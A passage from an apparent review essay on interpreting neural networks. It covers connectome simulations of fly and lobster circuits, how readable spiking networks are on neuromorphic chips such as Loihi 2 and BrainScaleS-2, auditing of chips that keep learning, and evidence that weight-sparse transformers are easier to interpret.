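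They then looked for the neurons in between. Even strong sugar input activated only 455 neurons in the whole brain. They took the 200 most active, stimulated each one alone, and silenced each one while the sugar neurons were firing. They found 47 that could each make MN9 fire on its own, and 14 of those also noticeably reduced MN9's firing when silenced.

To check such predictions in living flies, they used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons fire when light shines on them. They activated 106 types of neuron one type at a time and watched for movement of the proboscis:

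| Model's prediction | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Extends | 10 types | 1 type |
| Does not extend | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95% of the types, but always answering "does not extend" would have been right for 87%, because so few types have any effect. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% agreed with the experiments, or 84% if this screen is excluded.

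Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low salt concentrations. The model correctly predicted that they instead inhibit feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. In a separate circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Recordings confirmed the model's prediction that only the first group activates this neuron, though most people would expect both to do so from the wiring diagram alone. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody had tested that part of the explanation in flies.

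Most of the failures also have plausible explanations. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by inhibiting another neuron's background activity has nothing to inhibit. The model missed the role of one such neuron, Phantom. It also missed the role of Usnea, which probably relies on neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, along with gap junctions and neurons that don't spike. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

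This is good evidence that a spiking model of a whole brain can correctly predict the effects of interventions. The model seems to have done much better than the wiring-based model of the worm, though on easier tests. The worm model had to predict how strongly neurons respond across all measured pairs, while most of the fly predictions were yes-or-no answers about pathways from a known sense to a known movement.

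*Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" and not of the living brain. According to the review, models with such simple neurons can make predictions only about populations, not single cells. Shiu and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for yes-or-no questions about small, identified groups of cells.

### Motion detectors, and fifty answers to one problem

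Lappalainen and colleagues could not rely on a single constant for the fly's visual system, because detecting motion depends on how quickly each neuron responds. Their model covers 64 types of neuron, and all neurons of a type share the same settings. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the wiring diagram. The model's neurons do not spike, because many real neurons in this part of the brain don't. The researchers trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without showing it any recordings from flies. They repeated the training 50 times and got a different set of settings each time.

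They compared the models' activity with the results of 26 earlier studies. For 32 types of neuron, biologists knew whether the cell responds more strongly when light gets brighter or darker. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that performed the task best was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the fly's T4 and T5 cells detect motion, and largely reproduced how they work.

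There is also a short, testable explanation for why some T4 cells prefer upward motion. Each of these cells receives quick excitation from one spot in the visual field and slower inhibition from a spot just above it. Suppose, for illustration, that the inhibition takes 50 milliseconds longer to arrive and a bright edge takes 50 milliseconds to move between the two spots. If the edge moves up, the excitation arrives at time 0 and the inhibition at 100 milliseconds, too late to stop the cell from responding. If the edge moves down, both arrive at 50 milliseconds and cancel out.

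But not all the models matched the fly. One kind of T4 cell preferred upward motion in some models, as it does in real flies, but preferred downward motion in others and had no preference in the rest. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so models with the direction reversed did only 0.4% worse on average than correct ones. As in the lobster circuits, good performance did not guarantee the right mechanism. However, a single measurement from a fly could separate the groups. When only the models with the right direction for this T4 cell were kept, they also had the right light and dark preferences in two types of neuron that inhibit it.

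Even the best group of models had one mismatch. They predict that a flash of light excites a neuron called Tm4, but recordings show the opposite. The models also leave out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and motion detection is only one of the things this part of the brain does.

The models needed both the real wiring and training on the task to predict activity well. Models with the real wiring but random settings usually got the light and dark preferences right but not the direction of motion. Models trained on the task with only a coarse map, showing which cell types connect but not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly. In a separate test on artificial digit classifiers, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to predict a network's activity from its connections and task without knowing the weights. The median correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.85 when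 10% of possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. With rough estimates of the weights, it was above 0.9 at every density, so sparse wiring helps mainly when the weights are unknown.

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring alone to predict that six types of neuron in the fly's visual system help it see shapes. Those predictions still needed to be tested in experiments.

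### Three neurons that make a leg step

Many animals can walk without input from the brain, so something below the brain must generate the rhythm. Nobody had known how such a generator for walking was wired in any animal. In October 2026, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues reported in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking* (*Nature*) that they had isolated one with three neurons. It appeared for all six legs and in four wiring maps. The senior researchers, Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, also worked on the digital sphinx.

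The preprint *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025) simulated 4,604 neurons that control a fly's front legs. Its model units send continuous firing rates instead of spikes, partly because some of the real neurons don't spike. Nobody has measured these neurons' thresholds, gains or response times, so the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges and repeated each simulation many times. They switched on each of 933 neurons that carry commands from the brain, one at a time. Only 37 reliably made the leg's motor neurons fire rhythmically, including DNg100, which biologists already knew could make a fly walk.

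They then removed neurons from the simulation at random, putting a neuron back only if the rhythm stopped. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). DNg100 excites E1, which excites E2, which excites I1. After a short delay, I1 inhibits both of the others and so loses its own input. E1 can then start the cycle again. Rune Berg of the University of Copenhagen told The Transmitter, in *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026), that this was a bit surprising, because the traditional theory has two groups of neurons that inhibit each other like a seesaw.

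The three-neuron circuit didn't depend on spikes, but it produced a similar rhythm when the researchers rebuilt it from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which do spike. They did not repeat the search with spiking neurons.

The researchers tested two predictions in living, headless flies. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the legs step faster, as the model had predicted, but this experiment used only seven flies. Stimulating DNb08, a group of neurons whose function nobody had studied, produced rhythmic leg movements that looked like an insect feeling for the ground. Nobody has silenced E1, E2 or I1 in a living fly, so the claim that these particular neurons generate the rhythm rests on simulations.

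The three neurons can produce a rhythm alone, but the whole network may not produce it the same way. In the full simulation, silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, while silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. Stronger input also made the full network step faster, but it did not speed up the three-neuron circuit. Even the full simulation left some important leg muscles inactive and did not coordinate the left and right legs.

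Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute for Neuroscience looked for the same generator by tracing connections from neurons that control walking and stopping. They found five neurons, only one of which is in the three-neuron circuit. Neither group knows exactly why the results differ. Bidaye's group also has evidence from living flies that a generator exists. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* reports that each leg has its own rhythm, which appears when the fly gets less feedback from its legs.

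The three-neuron circuit is therefore a very good short description of the simulation and a promising hypothesis about the fly. It also weakens the case that spikes aid interpretation. Shiu's model uses spikes, Lappalainen's uses continuous voltages and Pugliese's uses firing rates, yet all three made correct predictions about real neurons or behavior.

### What the virtual flies on the internet lack

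*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), counts 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the map as the largest brain map to date. Because the nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, a simulation based on this map could in principle run from the senses to movement.

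People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing video games, controlling robots and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time with music, learned a single track, can't play others and makes little use of what it sees. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or train the connectome's own weights. Mineault likes the projects but says that in these cases the connectome is "beside the point", which is also the lesson of the digital sphinx.

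At a neuroscience conference in November, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus presented a more careful attempt. According to a Chinese news report, 许 (2026), *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, they connected each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that control it, and thousands of bristles and other sensors to the matching sensory neurons. When the virtual fly turned left or right, the simulated versions of neurons that steer real flies showed activity similar to that in living animals. Stimulating those simulated neurons also made the virtual fly turn. Researchers can't compare neural activity in a model with that in a real fly from a video of a fly playing a game, but they could here.

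### Innate circuits and learned content

The successful studies all looked at things that flies and lobsters do without learning them. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to each other and that their wiring drives what they do, while learning accounts for much of what the mammalian cortex does. This similarity makes the labels useful. MN9 lifts the proboscis in every fly, so Shiu and colleagues could compare a wiring map of one dead fly with experiments on about a thousand living ones. Even in the lobster, where synapse strengths may vary a lot, researchers can recognize LP in every animal.

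The researchers also asked a specific question. They knew which neurons sense sugar and which one moves the proboscis, so they had to explain only what happens between them, and they could test their answer in flies. Using the same model to explain what the whole brain does would have been much harder.

The wiring of an artificial network does not show what each neuron has learned in training. If engineers train a fully connected network twice, starting from different random weights, hidden neuron 57 in the second network may be unrelated to hidden neuron 57 in the first, even though the wiring diagram is the same. Someone who has worked out what the first network does may have to start again with the second.

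The same is probably true of whatever an individual fly has learned. If a fly learned to avoid a smell because some of its synapses became stronger, a map that only counts synapses may not show it. None of these studies tried to recover a memory from a fly's wiring.

A trained network's inputs and outputs have labels, so an analyst can still silence the neurons between them, as with the worm's touch reflex. Training doesn't always erase the labels of those neurons. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained their network, but its neurons kept their identities because the map fixed which neurons connect to which others and which ones share settings. When the researchers merged the cell types into three groups (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed), the trained models predicted real activity about as poorly as models with random settings.

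## What can be read and changed in software, on chips and in living tissue

Shiu and colleagues needed about a thousand living flies to test one model's predictions. The same kind of test on a trained spiking network in software takes a few lines of code. The difference is in access, meaning what an observer can see and change. Access is separate from how complicated the computation is. A turnstile welded inside a steel box is simple, but nobody can inspect or change it, while anyone can read and edit the whole table of 1,024 coin tosses even though it has no short description. Better access makes a network's state readable and predictions about interventions easier to test, but it doesn't make the algorithm shorter.

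### Six advantages over neuroscience

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, finds this job much easier than a neuroscientist's. Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives six reasons:

1. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, often millions, without noise.
2. They have the weights as well as the map of connections.
3. Many neurons are copies of each other, because image networks use the same weights at every position in the image. By Olah's count, the early layers of one well-known image classifier, InceptionV1, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million.
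4. Researchers can start with random noise and adjust it until it excites a chosen neuron strongly. If the result is a complete dog's head, the neuron isn't just detecting ears or fur.
5. They can silence, activate or edit any part. Olah cites an experiment that removed trees and windows from generated images by silencing neurons.
6. Everyone can study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know one particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector. A neuroscientist loses a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies.

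Olah adds that studying artificial networks has a moral advantage because no animals suffer, but also asks whether the networks themselves might someday deserve moral concern.

Neuroscientists have partial substitutes for some of these. Optogenetics lets them switch neurons on or off. To search for the input that most excites a real neuron, some use an artificial network as a stand-in for the neuron. Olah points out that such an input may contain things that excite only the stand-in. But biologists still don't know the strength or sign of most connections, even in the worm.

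Olah had dense networks in mind. Most of the advantages carry over to a simulated spiking network, and fewer of them survive on hardware that is less like ordinary software:

| Advantage | Simulation | Loihi 2 (digital chip) | BrainScaleS-2 (analog chip) | Self-assembled nanowires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record every neuron | yes | yes, at a cost in speed | coarsely, for a few seconds | only at the readout ports |
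| Read the weights | yes | yes | stored values, but not their exact effects | no |
| Identical copies | yes | yes, unless they learn | approximately | no |
| Optimize an input | yes, but less easily | yes, but less easily | the same, with noise | by trial and error |
| Silence or edit parts | yes | yes | yes, but results vary | hardly |
| Study the same network | yes | yes, unless it learns | only roughly | only on one device |

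### A spiking network in simulation

Intel's *Walk through Lava* (2022), a tutorial for the company's open-source neuromorphic software, builds a network in which three leaky integrate-and-fire neurons feed two others. One command records the membrane potentials for 100 time steps, another prints the six weights, and a third can change them. The network's input neurons fire at random, so repeating a run exactly also requires the same random numbers, which a programmer can reproduce.

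Recordings of a spiking network are larger because they cover many time steps. With 1,000 neurons and 100 steps, each input produces 100,000 potentials, compared with 1,000 activations in a plain dense network of the same size. At four bytes per number, recordings for a million images take up 400 gigabytes instead of 4. This is inconvenient, but an ordinary laboratory can easily handle it.

Spiking image classifiers like the one De Laet and colleagues studied also use identical copies of each filter, so they have the same advantage. They could lose it if they learn through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, because each copy receives spikes from a different part of the image. The copies' weights then diverge unless the software keeps them identical.

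Only the fourth advantage shrinks just because of spikes. Researchers usually optimize an input by following gradients. Exact gradients exist for some spiking models, and *Event-based Backpropagation for Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (Pehle, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) uses a training method based on them. An exact gradient can show how to raise a neuron's potential or make a spike come earlier, but the number of spikes changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Surrogate gradients smooth out the jumps, but following them may not make the neuron fire more. An analyst can run the network after every change and keep only the changes that increase firing. The final input then contains only what helped excite the neuron, as in a dense network, but the search may take longer or get stuck.

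### Loihi 2, a digital chip

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 has 128 cores that together hold up to about a million neurons and 120 million synapses. The membrane potentials in *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) are fixed-point numbers, so an observer can copy them exactly. Each neuron runs a short program, and according to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, one available instruction sends data from the neuron to a conventional processor on the same chip.

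Researchers could measure spikes, potentials, input currents, weights and the traces that learning rules use on the first-generation Loihi, but *Event-based attention and tracking on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) reports that measuring them affects the chip's performance. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) lists the overhead of setting up and monitoring networks among the constraints of Loihi 2. The largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and 1.15 billion neurons, according to Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better*. Recording one byte per neuron at 1,000 steps per second would produce more than a terabyte per second, and the chips can run much faster than that. An analyst would have to slow the system down or record only some of the neurons.

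Studying a software copy of a chip is often easier than studying the chip itself. In *Brian2Loihi*, Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021) describe a program that imitates the first-generation Loihi chip on an ordinary computer. They ran a recurrent network of 500 neurons on both for 100,000 time steps, and every spike matched. So researchers can use the copy to record anything that is slow to record on the chip. Loihi 2 allows custom neuron programs, so an exact copy would have to reproduce those too, including their rounding.

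To interpret a value read from a chip, an analyst must know what it represents. After a neuron spikes, the first-generation Loihi uses the memory that normally holds the neuron's potential to count how long it has been resting. An analyst who hadn't read the documentation could mistake this count for a voltage. On Loihi 2, spikes can also carry whole numbers of up to 32 bits, which are multiplied by the weights they reach. A record of only when these "graded spikes" occurred would omit those numbers.

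Intel also restricts who can use its chip. Anyone can run the company's software on their own computer, but only members of its research community get the lowest-level parts of the software, which are needed to use the chip. Membership is free for groups that qualify.

### BrainScaleS-2, an analog chip

BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University, represents membrane potentials as physical voltages. It has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapses, and runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. Its developers compare using it to doing a physics experiment. In *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022) explain that users cannot interrupt the circuits' activity or repeat it exactly.

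The chip can record single neurons in fine detail or many neurons more coarsely. Pehle and colleagues calculate what it takes to record all 512 potentials 500,000 times per second with 8 bits each:

$$512 \times 8 \times 500{,}000 \approx 2 \text{ billion bits per second}$$

This fills the memory in a few seconds, while the spikes alone need only about 0.12 billion bits per second. But each input in their experiment took only 38 microseconds, so the memory could hold tens of thousands of complete recordings. The resolution is a bigger problem, because the 2 microseconds between samples correspond to 2 milliseconds in a real neuron, and a lot can happen in that time. Pehle and colleagues expect continuous recording to need too many resources to be practical in larger analog systems, and to be impossible even in principle in some that use light or nanoscale devices.

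Access was more limited on Spikey, an older analog chip. Researchers could record every neuron's spikes but only one neuron's potential per run, as *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) explains. Recording the potentials of 100 neurons therefore took 100 runs. Because analog runs differ slightly, the result was a composite, a bit like a worm dataset assembled from different animals.

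*Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) reports that the small manufacturing differences mentioned earlier affect every neuron and synapse on the chip, so the circuits also differ from one another. Suppose the network's file describes two neurons identically, each with a threshold of 1, but on the chip one of them has a threshold of 1.05. If each receives three spikes of strength 0.34 at once, both potentials reach 1.02, and only the neuron with the lower threshold fires.

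Calibration reduces these differences. To correct how fast a neuron leaks, for example, software disturbs its voltage, records how quickly the voltage returns to rest, adjusts a current that controls the leak, and repeats this until the speed is right. Calibrating all the properties of the leaky integrate-and-fire neurons takes Müller and colleagues a few minutes from an outside computer, or about half a minute with the chip's own processors. But the circuits also fluctuate over time, as *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) notes, and no fixed setting can cancel that. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) reports that individual chips still differ in overall behavior after calibration.

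Two laboratories that load the same network onto two of these chips are therefore studying slightly different networks. They can avoid this by sharing one chip over the internet, which the Heidelberg software allows, but they still can't repeat a run exactly.

This noise also makes interventions harder to test. If an output neuron fires 100 times per run on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and silencing another neuron lowers the average to 98, an analyst would need about 50 runs with the second neuron active and 50 with it silenced for the difference to reach two standard errors. In a deterministic simulation, one run of each would be enough. The chip is fast enough that 100 runs take little time, so the main effect of noise is to make predictions statistical instead of exact.

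A simulation only approximates an analog chip. When Pehle and colleagues sent one spike to each of 50 neuron circuits, the average response agreed well with theory, but individual circuits may have deviated from it. They also trained small networks to sort points into the regions of a yin-yang symbol. Networks trained in simulation averaged 97.9% accuracy, and those trained on the chip averaged 96.1%. These results are close, but an explanation of the simulated network may not hold for every decision on the chip.

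### Networks that assemble themselves

Rager and Webster described a more extreme case, a network of tiny wires, in a 2022 LessWrong post. A manufacturer casts a drop of liquid containing the wires onto an insulating surface, where they settle into a network. Signals pass through the points where wires cross, and the network's structure changes with use. The arrangement is different in every device, and researchers send in and measure signals through a limited number of ports.

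Almost all of Olah's advantages are gone here. There is no list of weights, no two devices are the same, and a device can change while someone studies it. Nobody knew how to train such a network by controlling its connections directly. Rager and Webster thought the most promising method was to have an external digital computer adjust extra inputs to the device until it performed the task. They thought this computer might also help people understand the device. It would at least record the exact settings reached in training, though not how the wires responded to them.

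Rager and Webster knew of no interpretability research at the hardware level or on spiking networks, though Kim and Panda had published their heatmaps for spiking networks the year before. The post is best read as an early warning about a technology that was then far from practical AI. Its concern about access applies much more to materials like these than to neuromorphic chips in general.

### Does asynchrony make a network harder to interpret?

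The essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* predicts that brain-like networks would be hard to interpret because their neurons fire without a common clock. It also argues that the weights of analog devices would be properties of physical objects instead of files that anyone can copy, so merely reading the strength of a synapse could be a massive undertaking.

Asynchrony can make causes harder to trace, because whether a neuron fires can depend on the order in which spikes arrive, even when they arrive almost together. Suppose a neuron has a potential of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, and is about to receive two spikes, one that adds 0.6 and one that subtracts 0.6. If the positive spike arrives first, the potential reaches 1.1 and the neuron fires. If the negative spike arrives first, the potential drops to −0.1 and then returns to 0.5, so the neuron does not fire.

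In a simulation with time steps, the order in which the two spikes arrive within a step doesn't matter. The software adds up all the inputs for the step before it checks the threshold, so the spikes cancel. Most simulated spiking networks work this way, including the ones in Intel's tutorial, and so does the neuron in the opening table. The essay's argument from asynchrony therefore doesn't apply to them.

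It doesn't apply to Loihi 2 in any important way either. Intel describes the chip's cores as fully asynchronous, which is true of the circuits, but the neurons advance in time steps that the whole chip shares. *Efficient Neuromorphic Signal Processing with Loihi 2* (2021) confirms that both generations of the chip update their neurons in discrete time. Michaelis and colleagues' copy, which ran as an ordinary program, matched the first generation perfectly, and this is good evidence that the asynchronous circuits don't affect what the network computes.

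One commenter on the essay had guessed that asynchrony is probably an implementation detail that one could easily abstract away. The commenter also thought the essay's claim rested on intuition, because nobody had tried to interpret a capable asynchronous network or knew how to build one. The guess about asynchrony looks right for digital chips, but BrainScaleS-2 is a harder case because its neurons run in continuous time. A simulation with small enough steps can approximate them, but it may get the order of nearly simultaneous spikes wrong.

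The argument about analog devices is stronger, though it needs a correction. BrainScaleS-2 stores each weight as a 6-bit number in digital memory, so the weights are easy to read, but measuring how strongly a particular circuit responds to a given weight takes effort.

A timing code is just as hard to read when the neurons share a common clock, because the difficulty comes from the code the network learned, not from asynchrony.

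Another commenter, who had studied the brain for years, agreed that biological networks are hard to interpret neuron by neuron but argued that brains are easier to interpret at the level of whole systems. The substantia nigra, for example, has about the same location and function in different people, and even in different species. The brain also can't easily move a function to another region. The commenter doubted that someone with electrodes in their brain could learn to hide fear-related activity in another region while still feeling just as much fear.

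The essayist welcomed modular designs but suspected they have limits, because smarter animals seem to have more brain tissue without a fixed role, such as the cortex. The commenter thought this exaggerates the cortex's flexibility, because after a stroke mostly the tissue right around the damage takes over. A third person objected that fixed wiring proves little, since artificial networks also have it and can still learn very different functions by changing their weights.

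The reply about modules fits what biologists found in flies, where researchers can recognize the same neurons in every animal. The commenter proposed connecting large matrices in fixed ways, with narrow channels between them. Engineers could do this with dense networks, so it isn't an argument for spikes, and the commenter declined to call spiking networks inherently more interpretable.

### Auditing a chip that keeps learning

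Olah could study InceptionV1 for years because its weights never change, but a chip that learns while in use may have different weights every day. Loihi 2 can apply learning rules to its own synapses. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) describes processors on BrainScaleS-2 that read potentials and spike correlations and can rewrite the weights.

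Learning can also make a digital chip's results impossible to repeat exactly. Suppose a first-generation Loihi stores a weight in steps of 4, and a learning rule calculates a new value of 101. The chip rounds this to 100 with a probability of three-quarters and to 104 with a probability of one-quarter. This keeps the average correct, but two chips given the same input can end up with different weights. Michaelis and colleagues found small differences of this kind between the chip and their software copy, although the overall statistics of learning were the same.

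Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that models that keep learning after release undermine AI regulation. Rules such as the EU's AI Act assume that an auditor can inspect and document a finished model. If the model keeps changing, its certificate no longer describes the network in use, and the data it learns from may never be documented. They also expect the usual attribution methods to fail, and would rather have auditors study a network's overall dynamics, such as which patterns of activity it settles into and how stable they are.

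The point about certificates is a good one, but it concerns learning and not spikes. The same thing would happen to a dense network that updated itself every night. Learning is also optional on these chips. A connection that the programmer marks as static on Loihi keeps its weight for as long as the chip runs, so an auditor can inspect a network made of such connections like any other. (The paper's main performance example, a 3-billion-parameter language model on IBM's NorthPole chip, is an ordinary transformer with rounded weights, so it isn't evidence about spiking or on-chip learning.)

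Kashif and colleagues also say that weight changes on neuromorphic hardware are inherently difficult to record. That seems too strong for Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2. If each weight takes one byte, a full copy of the weights for a Loihi 2 chip's 120 million synapses takes 120 megabytes, and a copy for all of Hala Point takes about 138 gigabytes. A copy for BrainScaleS-2 takes less than 100 kilobytes. Daily copies would be cheap to store, but the manufacturer and the owner would have to allow them. A device in a remote place, or one with analog memory, would be harder to audit.

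Their own proposal avoids copying the weights. The chip would count how many synapses its learning rules have changed in a given period and divide that by the total:

$$\text{weight-change ratio} = \frac{\text{weights changed}}{\text{all weights}}$$

A low, steady ratio would suggest a mostly frozen model, and a sudden jump would indicate new learning or possibly tampering. The proposal also includes secure audit logs built into the hardware.

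A high ratio would be a useful warning, but a low one is weak evidence that the network still does what it did. A chip with a million synapses that changes 100 of them every hour has an hourly ratio of 0.01%. Over a year it makes 876,000 changes, enough to alter most of the network if they fall on different synapses. Even 100 changes could matter a lot if they affect the neurons that trigger an emergency stop. An auditor would do better to combine the ratio with regular copies of the weights, and to repeat the important ablations on each copy.

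## Whether sparsity, discreteness or size makes networks easier to read

Spiking networks tend to have fewer neurons active at a time than dense ones, their signals are on or off, and many of the spiking networks that people have explained are small or sparsely wired. Any of these properties could make a network easier to interpret, and engineers can get all of them without spikes. Several groups have built non-spiking networks that differ from ordinary ones mainly in one of these properties.

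### Fewer connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI on Python code. The models resemble GPT-2, but almost all their weights are zero. After each training step, the software kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and it gradually reduced the number it kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. About one activation in four is nonzero, so the models' activity is mildly sparse too.

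The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, the fewest parts of the network that can do the task while every other part stays frozen at its average activity. They gave each part an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep both the errors and the number of parts switched on low. This training uses surrogate gradients, as in spiking networks.

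On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Silencing only a circuit badly damaged performance on its task. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

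Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In a longer list, the same two brackets among 40 tokens average 0.05, so the model would wrongly write one. From this short description of the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure before anyone had tested for it, and the complete language model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

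Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also made its predictions worse, although larger models eased this trade-off. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They fully explained three circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The team's forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls the extra computation "a terrible cost" and describes the need to train a new model as a downside. As a partial remedy, the team trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with a translation between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in one sparse model then changed which mark the paired dense model produced.

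*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the search for circuits could also find ones that the model doesn't use. In a nonsense task that required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, it found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy.

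A second test used prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names in the prompts used for the search always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. Many searches found circuits that failed on nearly every prompt in which both names had the same gender. The complete model got 81% of those prompts right, so it must work differently from these circuits. Drori attributes the failures to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

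In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study one weight at a time. They remove the weight, note where the model's predictions change, and have another language model write a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. The rule passes if this reverses at least 75% of the change in predictions, and if restoring the weight everywhere else reverses at most 25%. The rule must also work on new text and apply to no more than half of it.

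| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, but about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. Out of every million possible weights, the sparse model has about 18,000 that lack a reliable rule for when they matter, compared with 985,000 in the dense model. Most of this difference comes from having fewer weights, and only a little from the nonzero weights being clearer. The rules don't describe what a weight computes.

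Removing weights after training seems to help much less. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more distinct modules, but the circuit for a typical class used about 11,000 of the network's 74,160 nodes before pruning and slightly more afterward. The pruned circuits contained between a third and a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network.

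The 16-fold reduction at OpenAI may be partly automatic too, because it is measured in connections. It is probably not entirely automatic, since Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. The results probably differ because OpenAI's models had to learn under the constraint, while Zhang's had already learned their solution. If so, sparse wiring would do little to make a spiking network easier to read if it was converted from a dense one and then pruned.

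### Fewer active neurons

Sparse activity is closer to what spiking networks offer, and researchers have also encouraged it in networks without spikes. Gao and colleagues mention earlier language models whose activation function makes their activity sparse. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, more of these models' neurons responded to a single concept, and the models were no worse at predicting text.

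A fair comparison of how easy networks are to read has to match their number of neurons as well as the quality of their predictions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which adding neurons to each layer made the neurons in toy models less polysemantic. Automated scores of how easily neurons can be labeled may not separate trained transformers from random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025), so a good score doesn't prove that a label captures something the network learned.

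The Dragon Hatchling is a more ambitious design. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe it as a link between language models and the brain. It has excitatory and inhibitory circuits, and its short-term memory consists of synapses that change as it reads. If neuron $i$ has activity $y_i$ and neuron $j$ then responds with activity $x_j$, the synapse between them changes by

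$$\Delta \sigma_{ij} = y_i \, x_j$$

These synapses do the job that attention does in an ordinary language model. The paper describes a version with spiking neurons, but the version that the company Pathway trained uses non-negative real numbers. Kosowski and colleagues report that it rivals GPT-2-style models of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Its activity is sparse, especially when the input is predictable. In one layer of a test model, between 4% and 7.5% of neurons were active while it read a new eight-letter word, and about 2.5% were active when the word repeated.

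The evidence for single-meaning synapses comes from a search for synapses that distinguish sentences about a topic from other sentences. The search found a "currency synapse" and a "country synapse". The currency synapse strengthens at both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling". To test it, the researchers had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mention no currency. The synapse had a higher value for the currency sentence in about 95% of the 2,500 possible pairings of a currency sentence with a politics sentence.

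The link to currencies is real, but it doesn't establish that the synapse has only one meaning. A synapse that also responded to prices, banks and taxes could pass the same test. Two good examples are also weak evidence about the other synapses. In one of the paper's models, each group of 8,192 neurons has 67 million possible synapses, so a search might find some that follow almost any common topic. The paper doesn't report silencing the currency synapse to see what changes, or running the same search on an ordinary language model.

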